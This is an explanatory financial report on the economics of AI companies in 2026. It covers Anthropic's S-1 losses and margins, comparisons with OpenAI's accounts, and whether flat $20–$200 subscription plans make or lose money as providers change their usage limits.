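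Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. This amount is also slightly more than the operating loss. When results are this close to zero, any one of several causes can decide whether a quarter ends in profit or loss.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Its operations still brought in $6.6 billion in cash in that period. This is possible because some expenses, like pay in shares and the donation charge, don't use cash, and because some customers pay in advance.

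### How a company can lose $80 billion without spending it

Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 was one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). But $72.4 billion of the loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans the lender can turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million on a note that converts into 10 million shares. At the time, a share is worth $10, so the shares are worth as much as the loan. A year later, a share is worth $30, and the investor can convert the note into shares worth $300 million. The company still lists the note as a debt, so its accountants raise the value of that debt from $100 million to $300 million and record the $200 million increase as a loss. The company hasn't paid anyone, and the loss exists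 only because its shares became more valuable.

Anthropic's shares did become much more valuable. Sacra reports a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the loss in quotation marks for this reason and argues that the notes were effectively shares already. Once a note converts, the company removes the debt from its accounts and stops recording revaluations of it.

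But the loss is at least partly real. In the example, the investor gets $300 million in shares for $100 million in cash, and the other $200 million comes at the expense of the existing shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company. This matters to anyone who wants to know what a share is worth.

In the third quarter, the same kind of charge accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 also include one, a $41.55 billion loss on convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). That brought its total net loss to $60.35 billion. The widely quoted figure of $38.5 billion is lower because OpenAI's accountants assigned $21.8 billion of the loss to other owners' interests.

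Zitron's headline about losses growing nearly eightfold therefore uses a figure that includes large financing items. The operating loss grew 2.4-fold, while revenue grew 3.5-fold.

### What "adjusted" leaves out

Both companies present adjusted results. Anthropic's exclude stock-based compensation, which is pay in the form of shares, and non-cash charitable contributions. In the third quarter these items came to $3.0 billion, and excluding them turned an operating loss of $567 million into an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion. About $1.96 billion of that $3.0 billion was the donation programme, so stock pay must have been roughly $1.1 billion.

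OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界, citing the Wall Street Journal. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, compared with an unadjusted loss of 3 cents per dollar at Anthropic.

Leaving out the donations makes some sense when judging the business of selling AI, since the company could end the programme without losing customers. Leaving out stock pay makes less sense, because a company that stopped giving AI researchers shares would have to pay them more cash or lose them. The unadjusted figures are therefore the better guide to whether a company covers its costs. By that measure, Anthropic has had one profitable quarter and OpenAI has not come close to one.

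### Sales through partners

Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those marketplaces. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20 of it. Under gross reporting, the AI company records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way.

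OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners, while Anthropic reports the full amount of such sales, as Dina explains. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. It also makes its costs look larger, because the partners' share is included in its expenses.

The difference caused confusion about OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In September, many news outlets reported that its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) put the figure at about $50 billion. Sources said that someone had adjusted the higher number upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. The $50 billion is more than four times the quarter's revenue because it reflects the pace at the end of September, after two months of growth.

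The difference in accounting explains part of the gap in revenue, perhaps more than half of it, but Anthropic still had higher sales than OpenAI. Gross reporting raised OpenAI's annualized figure by 40%. If the same percentage applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been $14 billion instead of $10 billion, still well below Anthropic's $17 billion. Subtracting the partners' share from Anthropic's revenue would not close the gap either. If about half of that revenue came through partners, they would have to keep more than 80% of that half to bring Anthropic down to $10 billion, and cloud companies' commissions are nowhere near that high.

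It explains none of the gap in profit.

### Who pays for the free users?

OpenAI's gross margin of 43% depends on what its accountants include in the cost of revenue. Nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users. Serving the rest also costs money, and Zitron's figures don't show which line of the accounts includes that cost.

OpenAI recorded $527 million of payments to Microsoft under sales and marketing. Microsoft mainly sells OpenAI computing, so OpenAI may be counting some free use as a cost of attracting paying customers. Moving that amount to the cost of revenue would lower the 2025 gross margin from 43% to 39%. Moving all $5.73 billion of sales and marketing would lower it to about -1%, but that would overstate the cost of free users because OpenAI also pays salespeople and buys advertisements. The operating loss would be $20.92 billion in every case.

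Free chat may cost OpenAI less than people expect. At the chip costs estimated earlier from DeepSeek's speeds, a user who asks ten short questions a day costs about 16 cents a month. For 1.1 billion free users, that is a little over $500 million a quarter, or about 5% of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss. Many free users ask fewer questions, but images, long conversations, extra reasoning and idle machines raise the cost. If the actual cost were five times as high, free users would account for about a quarter of the loss.

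Advertising has begun to offset some of this. OpenAI's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in August 2026, or about $250 million a quarter, which is half the lower estimate.

### Is Anthropic's gross margin really 85%?

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts Anthropic's margin at 85%, the same figure SemiAnalysis had suggested for the company's API sales in July. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, an 85% gross margin would mean that serving customers cost $2.4 billion.

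The $2.4 billion must be only part of the cost of running and building Claude, because Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same six months. The other $6.5 billion must have gone to training, experiments and other uses, possibly including serving free users. An 85% margin may fairly describe what Anthropic earns on a typical request from a paying customer, but it leaves out most of what the company spends on computers.

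Before the S-1 came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated a much lower gross margin, about 44% for the second quarter. This now looks too low. Compute and infrastructure took up 48% of revenue that quarter, so counting all of it as a cost of revenue, including training, would still leave a margin of 52%. Only large costs outside computing, such as the cloud partners' share of sales, could bring it down to 44%.

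The gross margin for the whole first half is 45% if all compute is counted as a cost of serving customers. The true figure is probably between 45% and 85%, depending on how one divides compute between research and customers and how one classifies the partners' share.

OpenAI kept 43% of its 2025 revenue after paying for what it classed as serving customers. Anthropic kept 45% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for all its computing, including research. The periods differ, and Anthropic's calculation leaves out support staff and other smaller costs, but Anthropic still covered a much larger set of costs with about the same share of revenue.

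### What changed in 2026

A year earlier, the two companies looked much more alike, and neither had enough revenue to cover its computing costs. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent roughly $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure, so it took in about 63 cents for each dollar spent. OpenAI took in 79 cents for each dollar it spent with Microsoft on research and on serving customers. Its real ratio was lower because it also paid other computing suppliers.

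Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the company could add machines. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was twelve times as high as a year before, while its compute spending was almost five times as high. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same period, but OpenAI had started the year with much larger costs.

By the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted costs were $20.9 billion, 1.4 times Anthropic's $14.5 billion, while its revenue was about 60% of Anthropic's. If OpenAI had cut its spending to Anthropic's level without losing any customers, its adjusted loss would still have been $4.5 billion. About three fifths of its loss therefore reflects higher spending, and the rest reflects lower revenue.

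The difference in revenue has much to do with who the customers are. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic got 79% of its revenue from payment by use and 21% from subscriptions. (Megalaa, Kan and Patel estimated about half that share for subscriptions, but the S-1 is the better source.) A company that pays by use automatically pays more when it gives Claude more work. About 11,900 customers each spent $100,000 or more in the year to September, and together they provided 74% of revenue. Anthropic also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

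OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, but most of them pay nothing. Flat-rate subscriptions, whether or not they lose money, limit how fast revenue can rise when people use AI more. OpenAI's shift toward business customers and coding suggests that it has reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic is vulnerable to losing large customers. Its five largest provide about 25% of its revenue, and business customers can switch quickly to a cheaper or better model. Wall Street Journal reporting, as cited by 金融界, suggests that some customers had already moved to OpenAI looking for a cheaper alternative to Claude.

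### Can each model pay for itself?

Research is an unusual expense because the benefit comes later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this to argue that an AI company can lose money even when its underlying business is healthy. In an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, he illustrated the point by treating each model as a small company.

Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a larger model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the next one.

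| Year | Income from the previous year's model | Training of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $0.1bn | -$0.1bn |
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $1bn | -$0.8bn |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | -$8bn |

Each finished model has earned twice what it cost to train, but the company's losses grow roughly tenfold every year because it is always paying to train a model ten times as expensive as the one it is selling. If training costs stopped rising in 2026 and the latest model also earned twice its training cost, the company would take in $20 billion and spend $10 billion, for a profit of $10 billion.

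The argument's arithmetic is correct, and it explains why a loss in one year is weak evidence about whether the investment was good. Whether the argument applies to real AI companies depends on two assumptions.

Some of a model's revenue goes to serving customers, so a model that brings in $200 million can't put all of it toward its $100 million training cost. At OpenAI's 2025 gross margin of 43%, $86 million would be left, which is less than the training cost. At 85%, $170 million would be left. The method of calculating gross margin is disputed, and the choice of method can determine whether the models in the example make or lose money.

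The other assumption is that a model sells for long enough. If competitors overtake the $100 million model after four months and customers leave, it brings in about $67 million instead of $200 million and loses money even if serving customers is free. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheaper models catch up quickly in mathematics, which makes this a serious concern.

Epoch AI tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and its successor, GPT-5.2, in December, so GPT-5 and its close variants were the company's main product for about four months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in roughly $6 billion in that time and kept about half after paying for inference. But OpenAI had probably spent more than that half on research in just the four months before GPT-5's release.

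OpenAI's audited accounts, which became public later, support this conclusion. Research cost $19.18 billion in 2025, an average of $6.4 billion every four months. At a gross profit of $3 billion per four months, OpenAI would need eight and a half months to earn back four months of research spending, twice as long as GPT-5 had. This calculation excludes sales, marketing and administration costs.

Defenders of the per-model view can rightly say that GPT-5's revenue shouldn't have to cover all of this research, because OpenAI used some of what it learned in GPT-5.2 and the GPT-6 models and spent some of the money on products like video generation. But GPT-5 also drew on earlier research, so it should bear part of that cost. A company also has to pay for failed experiments, which don't belong to any model. The more of its research a company leaves out of the calculation, the easier it is to show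 that every model makes a profit.

Anthropic's results fit Amodei's argument better. Its operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026 includes all its spending on models it hadn't yet released. If those models accounted for at least $8.6 billion (46%) of its $18.8 billion compute bill, the models on sale earned enough to cover everything Anthropic had spent on computing in 2025. That share is plausible if Anthropic's gross margin is near 85%, because most of its computing would then have gone to research. But some of that research went into models released during the same nine months, so the share for unreleased models may have been below 46%.

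In the example, the company makes money once it stops increasing its training budget. But if its competitors keep increasing theirs, its model may soon no longer be worth the price. Anthropic doesn't promise to repeat its second-quarter result, and in its S-1 it warns investors that its costs will increase and "our losses will continue".

### Google and Meta pay from other profits

Google and Meta can accept losses on AI for much longer because they have profitable businesses elsewhere. Google earns most of its money from advertising and also sells cloud computing. 财经网 lists Google's third-quarter revenue as $127.6 billion, about seven and a half times Anthropic's. Meta earns almost all of its money from advertising. Both companies report the cost of their AI models together with many other expenses, so outsiders can't tell whether a Gemini subscription makes money.

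They also use AI to improve products that already earn a profit. If a better model helps Google sell more advertisements next to its search results, the model can be worth its cost even if nobody subscribes to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, so they have to get the money from customers or investors.

Google also benefits from Anthropic's growth. It owns part of Anthropic and is one of its largest computing suppliers, so it earns something when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

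## Do flat monthly plans lose money?

Anthropic's flat plans, taken together, probably bring in more than they cost to serve. But the $200 plans from both Anthropic and OpenAI may well have lost money on the average subscriber in mid-2026, when their usage allowances were very large. Whether a plan loses money depends on how much of its allowance subscribers use, and neither company publishes that.

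A test found that the use covered by a $200 OpenAI subscription could cost $14,000 a month at API prices. In June 2026, a claim spread that the subscription could cost OpenAI itself that much. OpenAI's own cost is much lower.

### Light users pay for heavy ones

Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month for a plan. Eighty of them ask an occasional question and cost $2 each to serve, fifteen cost $20 each, and five run long jobs that cost $150 each. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $1,210. It loses $650 on the five heavy users and earns $1,440 on the eighty light ones.

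Now forty of the light users cancel and five more heavy users join. The 65 subscribers pay $1,300 and cost $1,880 to serve. The provider goes from a gross profit of $790 to a loss of $580 without changing the price or the allowance.

Light users could often save money by paying per token. At the API price of Claude Opus 5.5, ten short questions a day cost about $2.50 a month, an eighth of the price of Claude Pro. But many people choose a flat fee even when paying per use would cost less, which economists call flat-rate bias. *Paying too much and being happy about it* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) examined this bias in four analyses of three data sets and found it mainly among internet customers. Some customers make the opposite mistake and pay per use when a flat fee would cost less.

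*Flat-Rate Bias*, a text on cloud service pricing, draws on Lambrecht and Skiera to explain why people choose flat rates. A flat fee insures them against an unexpectedly large bill. It also removes what the researchers call the taxi meter effect, in which watching the fare rise spoils the ride. Finally, it is convenient, since customers don't have to estimate their usage.

Other researchers have found the same bias among gym members, and among bank customers who chose plans with larger allowances than they needed. Even professional buyers showed it in experiments about purchases for their companies. So light users of an AI plan won't necessarily all notice the $2.50 and switch.

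But heavy users gain the most from a flat fee, so they are the most likely to join and the least likely to leave. Economists call this adverse selection, and insurers face it when people who expect to get sick buy the most coverage. Free ChatGPT makes the problem worse because its text messages are unlimited, which gives light users little reason to pay. The $200 plans add to it because they mostly attract people who have already hit the limits of a cheaper plan.

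Some customers exploit the flat fee. In the July 2026 discussion that 许 reported, one SemiAnalysis analyst described startups that put about five personal subscriptions on the company card instead of buying business plans, then add another when they reach the limits. A colleague recommended this approach to any young company that doesn't care about the security features of a business account.

### Agents don't get tired

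With a chatbot, the subscriber's time limits the cost. Even someone who asks 200 short questions a day for a month, each in a new conversation, uses only about 3 million tokens, compared with 5 million for the hour of agent coding described earlier.

An agent also keeps working while its user sleeps, and one person can run several at once. That hour of coding costs $8.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices with caching, so an agent running nonstop would use about $6,000 worth of tokens in a 30-day month. A subscriber running four would use about $24,000 worth if the plan had no limits.

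Internet providers went through a milder version of this. When AOL replaced its hourly charges with a flat monthly fee in 1996, demand rose far beyond its forecast. But customers still had to sit at the computer to do much with the connection.

Metered accounts show how much people use AI agents when their employer pays. Palazzolo's *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors* describes a venture capital fund that gave five staff members enterprise Claude accounts. As they moved to more advanced models, the cost of each account rose to more than $1,000 a day, or more than $20,000 per person over 20 working days.

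Few customers use that much. SemiAnalysis estimates that the top 10% of customers provide most of the leading labs' API revenue. This benefits the provider because API customers pay for everything they use. If subscribers' use is just as uneven, a small minority may account for most of the cost of a flat plan while paying the same fee as everyone else.

### The June test

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought one of each Anthropic and OpenAI plan. Its staff ran randomly chosen long coding tasks until each account reached its weekly limit, then calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. According to the firm's summary, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, people had widely assumed that a $200 plan would run out after about $2,000 worth of tokens a month.

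A $200 Claude plan allowed about $8,000 of use a month at API prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*. Subscribers who used the full allowance would get use worth about 40 times their fee from Anthropic and about 70 times from OpenAI.

SemiAnalysis also calculated how much of the allowance an average subscriber could use before the provider's gross margin fell to zero. For the $200 plans, the limit was 10% at Anthropic and 5.7% at OpenAI. For the $20 and $100 plans, it was 20% at Anthropic and 11.4% at OpenAI. The limits were twice as high for the cheaper plans because those plans included half as much use per dollar.

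These values are for coding, which uses up an allowance fastest. A person who only chats would struggle to use even a tenth of the allowance.

### The October test

By October, SemiAnalysis had a more exact method. Subscribers see only a meter for each limit, from 0 to 100%. Megalaa and colleagues sent each model many copies of a prompt designed to use mostly one type of token, such as output or cached input, and watched how far the meter moved.

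If 10 million output tokens move the weekly meter by 5%, the plan allows 200 million output tokens a week. Repeating this measurement for every type of token shows how quickly each type uses up the weekly limit, and from those rates one can calculate how much of any kind of work the plan includes.

The plans' rates differed from the API's. A plan may charge relatively little for cached text and a lot for output, or favour one model over another, so the same $200 plan has a different API-equivalent value for each combination of model and task. Megalaa and colleagues therefore argue that it makes no sense to put a dollar value on a plan without naming both. Their own figures assume agent work. They also note that a provider can change the rates without telling anyone, so a measurement may soon be out of date.

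Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found that the $200 plans offered roughly equal usage of the companies' strongest models. Anthropic's plan included about $2,485 worth of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra. But the Claude subscriber still had half the plan left after reaching Fable's separate cap, while the ChatGPT subscriber had used the whole plan.

The fivefold difference in SemiAnalysis's headline applies to the mid-range models. Measured at API prices, a Claude plan gave subscribers about five times as much use of Opus 5.5 as an equally priced ChatGPT plan gave of GPT-6.1 Sol. The gap remained when SemiAnalysis counted tokens instead of dollars, so Opus's higher price doesn't fully explain it.

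In June, OpenAI's $200 plan had offered 1.75 times the value of Anthropic's. In four months that ratio fell to a fifth, an almost ninefold change. OpenAI had just halved the plan's allowance for new subscribers, but that explains only a factor of two. The other causes are harder to separate, because both companies had released new models and cut API prices, and SemiAnalysis had changed its method.

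The drop in the plans' dollar value since June exaggerates how much subscribers lost, because that value is based on API prices, which were cut. When OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Sol cheaper on the API, it kept the number of Sol tokens in its plans the same. The API-equivalent value of the plans fell, but subscribers could do as much work as before, and serving them cost OpenAI just as much. When Anthropic cut the Opus price, it raised its Opus allowances by about 20% on Max and 50% on Pro, which didn't fully make up for the lower price.

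OpenAI later cancelled the cut, so the old allowance is the relevant one. At the October rates, it would cover roughly $5,800 of Astra use, twice what SemiAnalysis measured.

### What a full allowance costs the provider

TechSpot's headline treats the API price as OpenAI's cost, but the technology site tbreak notes that $14,000 is an estimate of what the usage would cost at API prices, not necessarily what OpenAI spends on the subscriber. Similarly, a restaurant that gives its staff free meals loses the cost of the food and cooking, not the menu price. It also loses a sale if the meal takes a table from a paying guest.

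The provider's cost for a subscriber is the API-equivalent value of the plan, times the share of the allowance the subscriber uses, times the cost of serving a dollar's worth of API use. The plan breaks even when that cost equals the fee:

break-even utilisation = monthly fee ÷ (API-equivalent value × serving cost as a share of the API price)

A fully used $200 Claude plan provides $8,000 of usage a month at API prices. If serving costs 15% of the API price, that usage costs Anthropic $1,200, and the plan breaks even if the average subscriber uses $200 ÷ $1,200, or about 17%, of the allowance. If serving costs 30%, full use costs $2,400 and the break-even point falls to about 8%.

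| Serving cost, share of API price | $200 Claude plan: cost at full use | Break-even utilisation | $200 ChatGPT plan: cost at full use | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,200 | 17% | $2,100 | 9.5% |
| 25% | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| 30% | $2,400 | 8% | $4,200 | 4.8% |

*Based on the allowances SemiAnalysis measured in June 2026.*

The middle row matches SemiAnalysis's published break-even points, so the firm must have assumed a serving cost of about 25%. With the 85% API margin that its analysts gave for Anthropic in July, the $200 Claude plan would break even at 17% instead of 10%.

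The lower rows may be more realistic for OpenAI, whose cost of revenue was 57% of revenue in 2025. That figure combines subscriptions and API sales, so it doesn't give the cost of a dollar's worth of API use, but it offers little support for a number as low as 15%.

If serving costs 15% of the API price, a $200 fee covers about $1,333 of API-equivalent use on either plan, whatever the size of the allowance. That is 159 hours of the coding example on GPT-6.2 Astra, or nearly a full working month with one agent always running. A programmer who keeps two agents running all day costs the provider more than the fee. The allowance caps the provider's loss on one person, which at June's limits was $1,000 a month for Claude and $1,900 for ChatGPT.

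In the July discussion, the SemiAnalysis analysts said they were fairly sure that average utilisation of the $200 plans was well above the break-even shares of 10% at Anthropic and 5.7% at OpenAI. They concluded that these plans probably had negative gross margins. This is an outside estimate, but a reasonable one given who buys a $200 plan. At a serving cost of 15%, Anthropic would still have made a small profit if "well above 10%" means 15% utilisation, but it would have lost $160 a month on the average subscriber at 30%.

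OpenAI has misjudged utilisation before. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was losing money on the $200 Pro plan, then about a month old, because people used it much more than expected. He had chosen the price himself and expected it to make money. The models, the allowances and the cost of inference have all changed since, so we can't infer from his remark whether the plan loses money today. But his mistake does show that utilisation is hard to predict, even for the company that can see the data.

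### What the accounts imply

Anthropic's accounts provide a better test of whether subscriptions as a whole lose money than any estimate for a single plan. Kahn reports from the S-1 that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. Kedrosky (2026) also puts their share at about 80% in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. That leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions.

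Anthropic put its cost of revenue for the same six months at $2.4 billion, which covers serving both subscribers and API customers. Even if subscribers had caused all of that cost, their fees would have exceeded it by $800 million.

Subscribers caused only part of it. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions can take up more than 40% of Anthropic's inference computing. However, they put subscriptions at only 10% of revenue, which is half the share given in the S-1.

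A change over time can't explain that difference. Subscriptions made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $7.0 billion. Subtracting the first half's $3.2 billion leaves $3.8 billion for the third quarter, around 22% of that quarter's revenue. So the share was steady or rising slightly just before SemiAnalysis published its 10% figure.

Anthropic's method of calculating annualized revenue doesn't explain much either. According to a Reuters Breakingviews definition quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of consumption sales by 13 and monthly subscription revenue by 12, then adds the two. This gives more weight to whatever grew fastest in the latest month. But consumption sales would have had to more than double in a few weeks, with no growth in subscriptions, for the subscription share to fall from 22% to 10%.

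The most likely remaining explanations are that SemiAnalysis counted fewer plans, perhaps leaving out business seats, or that its estimate was too low. The firm called the numbers rough. There is no official figure for the share of computing, so the table below uses 40% in both columns.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Subscriptions at 10% of revenue | Subscriptions at 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
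| Subscription revenue | $1.6bn | $3.2bn |
| Serving cost, at 40% of the total | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |
| Gross margin on subscriptions | 41% | 70% |
| API-equivalent use per $1 of fees | $6.00 | $2.70 |

*The last row assumes that a dollar's worth of API use takes the same computing for subscribers as for API customers.*

Even with SemiAnalysis's own shares, subscriptions would earn a gross profit, though a much smaller one than API sales. The firm could still be right that the $200 plans lose money, because cheaper plans with many light users could more than cover those losses.

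The last row also gives a rough idea of average utilisation. SemiAnalysis's June break-even points imply that Claude plans allowed $20 to $40 of API-equivalent use per dollar of fees, depending on the plan. Utilisation was therefore between 7% and 13% if the average subscriber used $2.70 per dollar, and between 15% and 30% if they used $6.

This calculation depends on the $2.4 billion figure, and companies have some freedom to decide which computing counts as serving customers. If the true cost were twice as high, the subscribers' share would be $1.9 billion. Subscriptions would still make money if they brought in 20% of revenue, but would lose money if they brought in 10%. A plan that only breaks even in this calculation contributes nothing toward paying for the next model.

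The evidence on OpenAI is older and weaker. Its gross margin was 43% in 2025. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI's revenue split had reversed to 40% consumer and 60% business, which suggests that consumers brought in more than half in 2025. If consumer plans brought in 60% of revenue that year and made no gross profit, the other 40% could not have produced a 43% margin, even if it cost nothing to serve. The plans therefore seem to have made some gross profit in 2025. But OpenAI may count part of its free use as marketing, which would raise the reported margin, and subscribers have handed far more work to agents since then.

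### When every machine is busy

A plan can cover its costs and still be a poor use of the provider's computers. A subscriber who uses 10% of the June allowance on the $200 Claude plan gets usage that would cost $800 at API prices. If serving it costs Anthropic 15% of that price, or $120, the company makes a gross profit of $80. Selling the same usage through the API would make $680.

If Anthropic has spare machines, the $80 is a gain. But if it lacks capacity and has to turn away an API customer who would have paid $800 for the same tokens, it gives up a gross profit of $680 to earn $80. The $600 difference is the opportunity cost of serving the subscriber, which doesn't appear as an expense in the accounts.

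Parekh argues that, across the industry, while computing is scarce, companies can't sell the tokens they provide to subscribers at a discount for the full API price. SemiAnalysis expected computing to limit Anthropic's growth, which would make this lost revenue especially large for Anthropic. It estimates that subscribers bring in 10% of revenue and use 40% of inference, which means API customers bring in six times as much revenue per unit of computing. Using the S-1's revenue share instead, they bring in 2.7 times as much. Megalaa and colleagues calculate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's average revenue per megawatt of computing capacity by about $36 million.

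These numbers are upper limits on the loss. A subscriber who works at night may use machines that would otherwise be idle, in which case the opportunity cost is close to zero. Anthropic might also have to cut its API prices to sell all the capacity that subscribers use. And if their plan disappeared, most subscribers would use less AI or go to a competitor rather than buy $800 of API credit.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's accounts did include the cost of scarcity, through its expensive short-term computing contracts. Any extra use by subscribers in those months either displaced a sale or required more of that short-term capacity. An average serving cost of 15% therefore understates the cost of that extra use.

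### Cheap plans as advertising

Megalaa and colleagues call the plans heavily subsidised, but think the subsidy can make economic sense as a way to win customers. For example, OpenAI repeatedly reset its subscribers' usage meters early, which gave them extra use for free. Megalaa and colleagues credit the resulting goodwill with part of the recent growth of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The resets also put pressure on Anthropic, which withdrew planned cuts to its own limits several times.

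The argument is strongest for programmers, who may learn to use an agent on a personal plan and then ask for it at work. Suppose the average $200 Claude subscriber uses 30% of the June allowance and costs Anthropic $160 a month more than the fee, or $1,920 a year. A business that spends $100,000 a year on the API at an 85% margin earns Anthropic $85,000 in gross profit. That covers the losses on 44 such subscribers, so the plan breaks even if one in 44 persuades an employer to spend that much.

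Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real rate is one in 44 or one in 4,000. Some of those employers would have bought Claude anyway.

Falling costs could make flat plans more profitable. SemiAnalysis predicts, according to Tom's Hardware, that serving models as good as Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model in mid-2026, could soon be profitable at $20 a month. A provider can therefore lose money on a subscriber this year and earn it back later, as long as the subscriber stays and is content with a model of that ability. It is doubtful that subscribers will be content, because people who pay for AI mostly want the newest models, and Tom's Hardware expects companies to reserve more of those for customers who pay per token.

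Critics of the plans doubt the subsidy can last. Caswell (2026), in *'The math doesn't work'*, interprets the June results as showing that heavy users get an enormous discount the companies can't sustain. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions altogether, because customers now deploy agents that take more steps and use more tokens per task.

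The labs' choices partly support the critics. SemiAnalysis analysts said in July that the labs steer large customers to metered plans, such as Claude Enterprise, because that is where the profit is. The labs would have no reason to do this if they earned as much from heavy subscribers as from API customers. The analysts believed the shift to metered plans had helped Anthropic reach its operating profit in the second quarter.

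Competition also weakens the marketing argument. If OpenAI doubles its subscribers' allowances and Anthropic does the same, neither gains customers from the other and both pay for more computing. But a company that cuts back alone may lose its most enthusiastic users, so both can end up with larger allowances than either would choose. Anthropic's withdrawn cuts fit this pattern.

Only subscribers who run large jobs through every week of the month get the full 40-fold or 70-fold discount, though critics sometimes treat it as if every subscriber did. Some plans' limits are also easier to reach than others. In October, the ChatGPT Pro plans had no five-hour limit, so their subscribers could use leftover allowance at the end of the week, while many Claude subscribers could not.

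### The figures that would settle it

Whether a plan loses money depends mostly on the average utilisation of its own subscribers. At June's limits, the $200 Claude plan would have been profitable at every serving cost in the break-even table if its subscribers had averaged 5% utilisation, and would have lost money at every one if they had averaged 20%. An average across all plans would be much less useful, because millions of people on cheap plans could hide a large loss on expensive ones.

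The companies would also have to publish what subscribers' requests cost to serve. Anthropic's S-1 divides revenue between subscriptions and consumption, but its $2.4 billion cost of revenue covers both. Dividing that cost the same way would replace SemiAnalysis's 40% estimate with a reported figure and show whether subscriptions make a gross profit.

Judging the plans as marketing would require knowing how many subscribers later bring in a business customer and how long the light users stay. The opportunity cost depends mainly on how often the provider has to refuse or delay paying API customers when subscribers are most active. Both companies can measure all of this from their own records, and they have little reason to share it with each other.

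## How have providers changed what a subscription includes?

Since mid-2025, the large AI companies have mostly kept their monthly fees the same but changed how much use the fees cover. They have added weekly limits, made expensive models count more toward usage limits, and moved some kinds of use to prepaid credits. Several of the biggest cuts never took effect or lasted only weeks, because subscribers protested while a competitor was offering more. By December 2026, people on $100 and $200 plans had kept or regained most of what the cuts would have taken away, but subscribers to the $20 Claude plan now had to pay extra for Anthropic's strongest model.

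### Five-hour and weekly limits

A five-hour limit spreads demand over the day, so the provider needs fewer chips for its busiest hours. A weekly limit caps total use over the week. Suppose a plan allows 10 units of work per five-hour period. A programmer who works through two such periods a day, five days a week, uses at most 100 units. An agent that runs day and night goes through 33.6 periods a week and could use 336 units. Adding a weekly limit of 100 units would not affect the programmer, but it would cut the agent's maximum use by about 70%.

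Anthropic added weekly limits to Claude Code, its coding agent, in the summer of 2025. The technology writer 张勇毅 (2026) reports in *为什么AI服务订阅制，注定会走向消亡？* that the company blamed users who ran agents around the clock, some of whom each used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The weekly limits remain and now apply to all use of Claude on the main paid plans.

Google made a similar change to Antigravity, its coding tool. The Ultra plan once promised no weekly limit. A subscriber complained in *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the usage allowance for Claude models would take two days to refresh instead of five hours. Google then changed the plan's description to "Highest weekly rate limits".

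On October 30, 2026, Anthropic dropped the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan, which it also renamed from Max 20x to Ultra. Developers had often hit the cap in the middle of a job. 凤凰网 interprets the change as a response to OpenAI, which had doubled several of its own limits the day before. The weekly allowance did not change, so verified Ultra subscribers can now use it up faster.

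### Counting expensive models at a higher rate

A provider can also keep the limit and change how quickly a model uses it up. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it counted use of the model double on subscription plans, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This matched the model's API price, which was exactly twice that of Claude Opus 4.8.

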